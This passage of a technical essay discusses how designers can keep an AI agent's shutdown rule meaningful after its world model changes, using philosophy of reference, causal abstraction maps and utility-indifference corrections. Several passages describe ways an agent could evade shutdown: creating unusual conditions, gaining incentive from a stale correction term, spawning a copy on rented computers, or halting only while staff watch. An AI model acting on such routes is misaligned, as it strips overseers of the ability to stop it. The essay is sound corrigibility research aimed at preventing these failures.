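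*Naming the Colours* (Lewis, 1997) suggests where such a line might go. Lewis is willing to give up some common opinions about colour but not others. For example, he doubts that a theory's "colours" deserve the name if they vanish when nobody is looking. Similarly, an event that stops the agent only while staff are watching would not deserve to be called a shutdown, however many other clauses it satisfied.

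In another respect, his definitions are too loose for a safety rule. He defines red as the surface property that typically causes an experience of red, where "typically" means under the conditions people mostly encounter. Sodium vapour light distorts colours, but it is too unusual to count against the definition. An agent may be able to create unusual conditions itself, so an event that "typically" stops it could fail to do so whenever that served the agent's goal.

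In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) describes the puzzle that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions contribute to any such definition. Designers of a shutdown rule are better placed than people who interpret an existing word, because they write the definition themselves and can mark the fixed clauses before the search. If they marked the clauses afterwards, they could fit the definition to whatever candidate they had found.

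### Reference without a correct description

A rival account holds that a name can keep its referent even if people's theory of it is badly wrong. Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, and that each later speaker picks up this reference from earlier ones. He imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen his incompleteness theorem from a man named Schmidt. People who had heard only that Gödel proved the theorem would still be referring to Gödel when they used his name, even though Schmidt fits their description. Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended this account to words for kinds of things, such as "gold" and "water".

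On this view, "shutdown" might refer to the kind of event that took place when engineers first tested the button and wrote "shutdown" in the log. To find that kind of event in the new world model, testers would feed in the sensor records from every logged shutdown and look for a condition that holds at all of those times. This search could succeed even if several clauses of the role model were false.

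Many conditions held at the times of the logged shutdowns. For example, the lamp was lit, a relay was open, and the forklifts stood still. The obvious way to determine which of these the engineers were naming is to describe the event's causes and effects. But that description can refer to an event that is no longer useful. Suppose the logged shutdowns all consisted of a breaker opening, and the agent now runs on machines in several buildings. The breaker still opens, but that no longer stops the agent.

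For a shutdown rule, what the event does now matters more than which event the engineers originally named. The log is still good evidence, and the designers can use it without giving up Lewis's method. The blog post *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* points out that a defining theory can include a claim about origins, for example that Aristotle stands at the causal origin of our use of his name. The role could likewise include the clause that $S=1$ at the logged times, but this clause should be optional because new hardware can make it irrelevant.

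### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose that nine in ten model updates preserve the shutdown event, and that the search misses a real event 30 per cent of the time but never reports a false one. Out of 100 updates, the search finds nothing in 37, made up of 10 in which the event is gone and 27 in which it is still there. When the search finds nothing, the probability that the event is still there is therefore 27/37, or about 73 per cent. If the search misses only 1 per cent of real events, that probability falls to about 8 per cent.

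The event may also be spread over more than one model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) studies detailed models that each describe only part of a coarser one. In its example, one research group has modelled hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, two species of deer, and squirrels. The two models cover the whole ecosystem only when combined. An agent might similarly use one model for the warehouse's wiring and another for the machines that run its successors. Neither would fit a role that includes both the button and the successors, so separate searches would find nothing. A combined search needs the models to share some variables, because otherwise they contain no information about how one model's variables depend on the other's.

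A world model can also be too coarse. If the agent predicts deliveries equally well without distinguishing "shut down" from "out of orders", it may merge the two into one value, "idle". No state of the model then corresponds to shutdown, although nothing has changed in the warehouse. The designers should restore the distinction in the model and not change the shutdown mechanism.

Testing the anchors alone helps narrow down the explanation. If pressing the button in the world model still stops the activity, the model contains some route from the button to the activity. The likely cause is then a false clause or a set of allowed interventions that is too broad, as with the two relays in series. If the equation for the activity depends directly on the button, the model has no intermediate variable and is too coarse. If a press has no effect, testers can pull the plug instead. If that has no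 effect either, they should check whether the variable they took for the button changes at the times of recorded presses. Elimination is a serious possibility only after the anchors pass this check.

A proof that no map exists is much stronger evidence than a failed search, but its significance depends on exactly what was proved. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that some state maps are incompatible with every high-level model. In the example of the two supply lines, one of which can fail alone, $S=1$ when both are dead. Cutting the other line by hand makes shutdown more likely but fixes none of the variables $B$, $S$ and $A$. The intervention can't translate into doing nothing, because it changes the probabilities, or into setting a variable, because all three still vary. So no causal model of the three variables can match this behaviour, whatever its equations.

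That argument rules out every high-level model for one map, but to establish elimination, the designers must rule out every map for one role model. In a small finite model, they can do this by exhaustive search. Sometimes a single run is enough. For example, if a press suspends the agent but starts a copy, the button and activity anchors contradict the role. Even then, the proof applies only to the chosen role, anchors and allowed interventions. The proof about the relays in series was valid even though that warehouse had a working shutdown mechanism.

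If the event really has been eliminated, no translation of the rule will work. The designers need a new way to stop the agent and a new role model to describe it before the new world model controls anything.

### Rewriting the rule

After a successful match, the repair is short. Let $z$ be the state of the candidate realizer in the new model when the rule applies. The condition "$\tau_S(z)=1$" replaces the old reference to shutdown, including in the correction term for utility indifference:

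$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if } \tau_S(z)=0\\[2pt] U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if } \tau_S(z)=1\end{cases}\qquad f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \tau_S(z)=0;a_1]-E[U_S\mid \tau_S(z)=1;a_1].$$

A rule that refers to the button press uses $\tau_B$ in the same way. If the agent can't observe $z$, it adds up the probabilities of all the states that mean $S=1$. For example, if its model gives a probability of 0.90 that both parallel relays are open, 0.06 that only one is, and 0.04 that neither is, then the probability of shutdown under the AND map is 0.90. The designers should check that this probability is above zero before the agent acts. A surjective map guarantees that some state means $S=1$, but the model may assign zero probability to all such states, which would leave the second expectation undefined.

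Locating the shutdown event with the map does not make the agent indifferent to it. In the earlier example, the agent expected 100 units from normal operation and 5 from shutdown, so the correction was 95. Suppose the new model includes better routes through the warehouse, and normal operation is now worth 140. If the software still uses the stored correction of 95, the shutdown branch is still worth 100, and the agent expects 40 more units if it prevents a shutdown. The software must recompute the correction with the new model, which gives 135. The other faults of utility indifference, such as the incentive to manage the news, remain.

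A match also doesn't show that the role captures what the designers wanted. The old model may have treated "the power is off" and "the computation has stopped" as one event, while the new model separates them because the computers can run on batteries. Whichever event fits the role's clauses counts as the match. If the activity anchor tracks only forklift movements, the matching event could leave the agent computing and sending messages.

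The repaired rule still contains $U_N$ and $U_S$, which the designers wrote in the old vocabulary. $U_S$ might need only the activity anchor, but a $U_N$ that counts delivered orders needs translations of "order" and "delivered", which the shutdown map does not provide.

### Translating a whole utility function

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a method that translates the entire utility function at once, for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after motor symbol $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The symbols stay the same when the model changes, so they serve as fixed reference points for the translation.

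The method looks for a function $\phi$ that translates each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The new utility of a state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. To find $\phi$, the algorithm also fits a function in the opposite direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. It adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, it minimizes

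$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, summed over the columns of the matrices. (The paper prints an extra factor in the two sensor terms, but the matrix sizes rule it out and the paper's own description omits it.)

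In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which makes small improvements until it can find no more, from ten random starting points. In the best result, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, the new second position maps to the old second, and the new fourth maps to the old third. The new middle position maps to the old second and third positions, each with a probability of about one half. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as hoped.

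The middle position shows how de Blanc's method differs from a role test. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the five new positions would have utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. An intermediate value may be acceptable for a goal that comes in degrees, but a shutdown rule translated this way would count some states as half a shutdown. The method also always produces a best $\phi$, even if the new model contains nothing like the old concept, and has no threshold for rejecting it. It therefore can't distinguish a reductive shift from an eliminative one.

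On the other hand, it needs no role model, and it can be run in advance. De Blanc suggests that programmers write the utility function for one model they understand, then translate it automatically into a whole family of possible models before switching the agent on. He describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models, and leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and replaced sensors or motors. The hill climbing also found several local optima, so different runs could give the agent different goals.

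### Matches across repeated updates

An agent that keeps learning will go through many updates. The designers can chain exact matches across these updates by applying the maps in turn, as long as the allowed interventions correspond.

When a model is simplified in several approximate steps, the overall error can be large even if the error at each step is small. Rischel and Weichwald illustrate this with two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further one removes the influence of the first. With both machines at their highest setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above 1, the lowest value on the scale. The final model gives about 1 per cent by the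 paper's formulas, although the paper prints 0.01 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that two steps with arbitrarily small divergences can have an arbitrarily large combined divergence.

Their own measure, based on the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, does not have this problem, because the combined error is at most the sum of the separate errors. For the air conditioners, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. The proof requires the triangle inequality and a guarantee that applying the same translation to two distributions can't move them further apart. A metric on states may not provide this guarantee, as with the line that counts as dead below 10 volts. Beckers and colleagues show that an error $\alpha$ in the low-level model can grow to $k\alpha$ after translation. If voltages come in steps of 0.1, a single step can change $S$ by 1, so $k$ is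 10. An error of 0.2 volts then gives a bound of 2, which is useless because $S$ can't be wrong by more than 1.

In the warehouse, suppose that forcing a shutdown stops the agent with certainty in the role model, with probability 0.98 in the first new model, and with probability 0.94 in the second. The distances, calculated in bits, are as follows:

| Models compared | Probability that the agent stops | Distance |
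|---|---|---|
| Role model and first new model | 1 and 0.98 | 0.100 |
| First and second new models | 0.98 and 0.94 | 0.089 |
| Role model and second new model | 1 and 0.94 | 0.175 |

The combined distance is less than 0.189, the sum of the distances for the two steps, as the theorem requires. But if the designers accept any step with a distance below 0.15, both updates pass even though a direct comparison with the role model fails.

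The designers of a shutdown rule could divide the tolerance among the updates, but this soon becomes impractical. With ten updates, each would get a distance of 0.015. Starting from a perfect match, that allows a failure probability of only about 0.045 per cent, compared with about 4.4 per cent for the full 0.15. It is better to find the candidate using the chain, then test the combined map directly against the original role model. Rischel and Weichwald wanted a bound on accumulated errors because modellers often can't compare their latest model with the truth. The designers still have the document that defines the role, so they can repeat the comparison after every update, and they should keep the role as they first wrote it.

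A chain of exact matches can also preserve an omission from the first model. Suppose the first model had no variable for rented computers, and the second shows that a shutdown starts a copy of the agent on them. The map from the second model to the first can discard the new variable, because that variable affects nothing the first model represents. Every link is then exact, and the combined map still gives $S=1$ while the copy runs. After each update, testers therefore need to list again everything the candidate affects and check whether the activity anchor should cover more than before.
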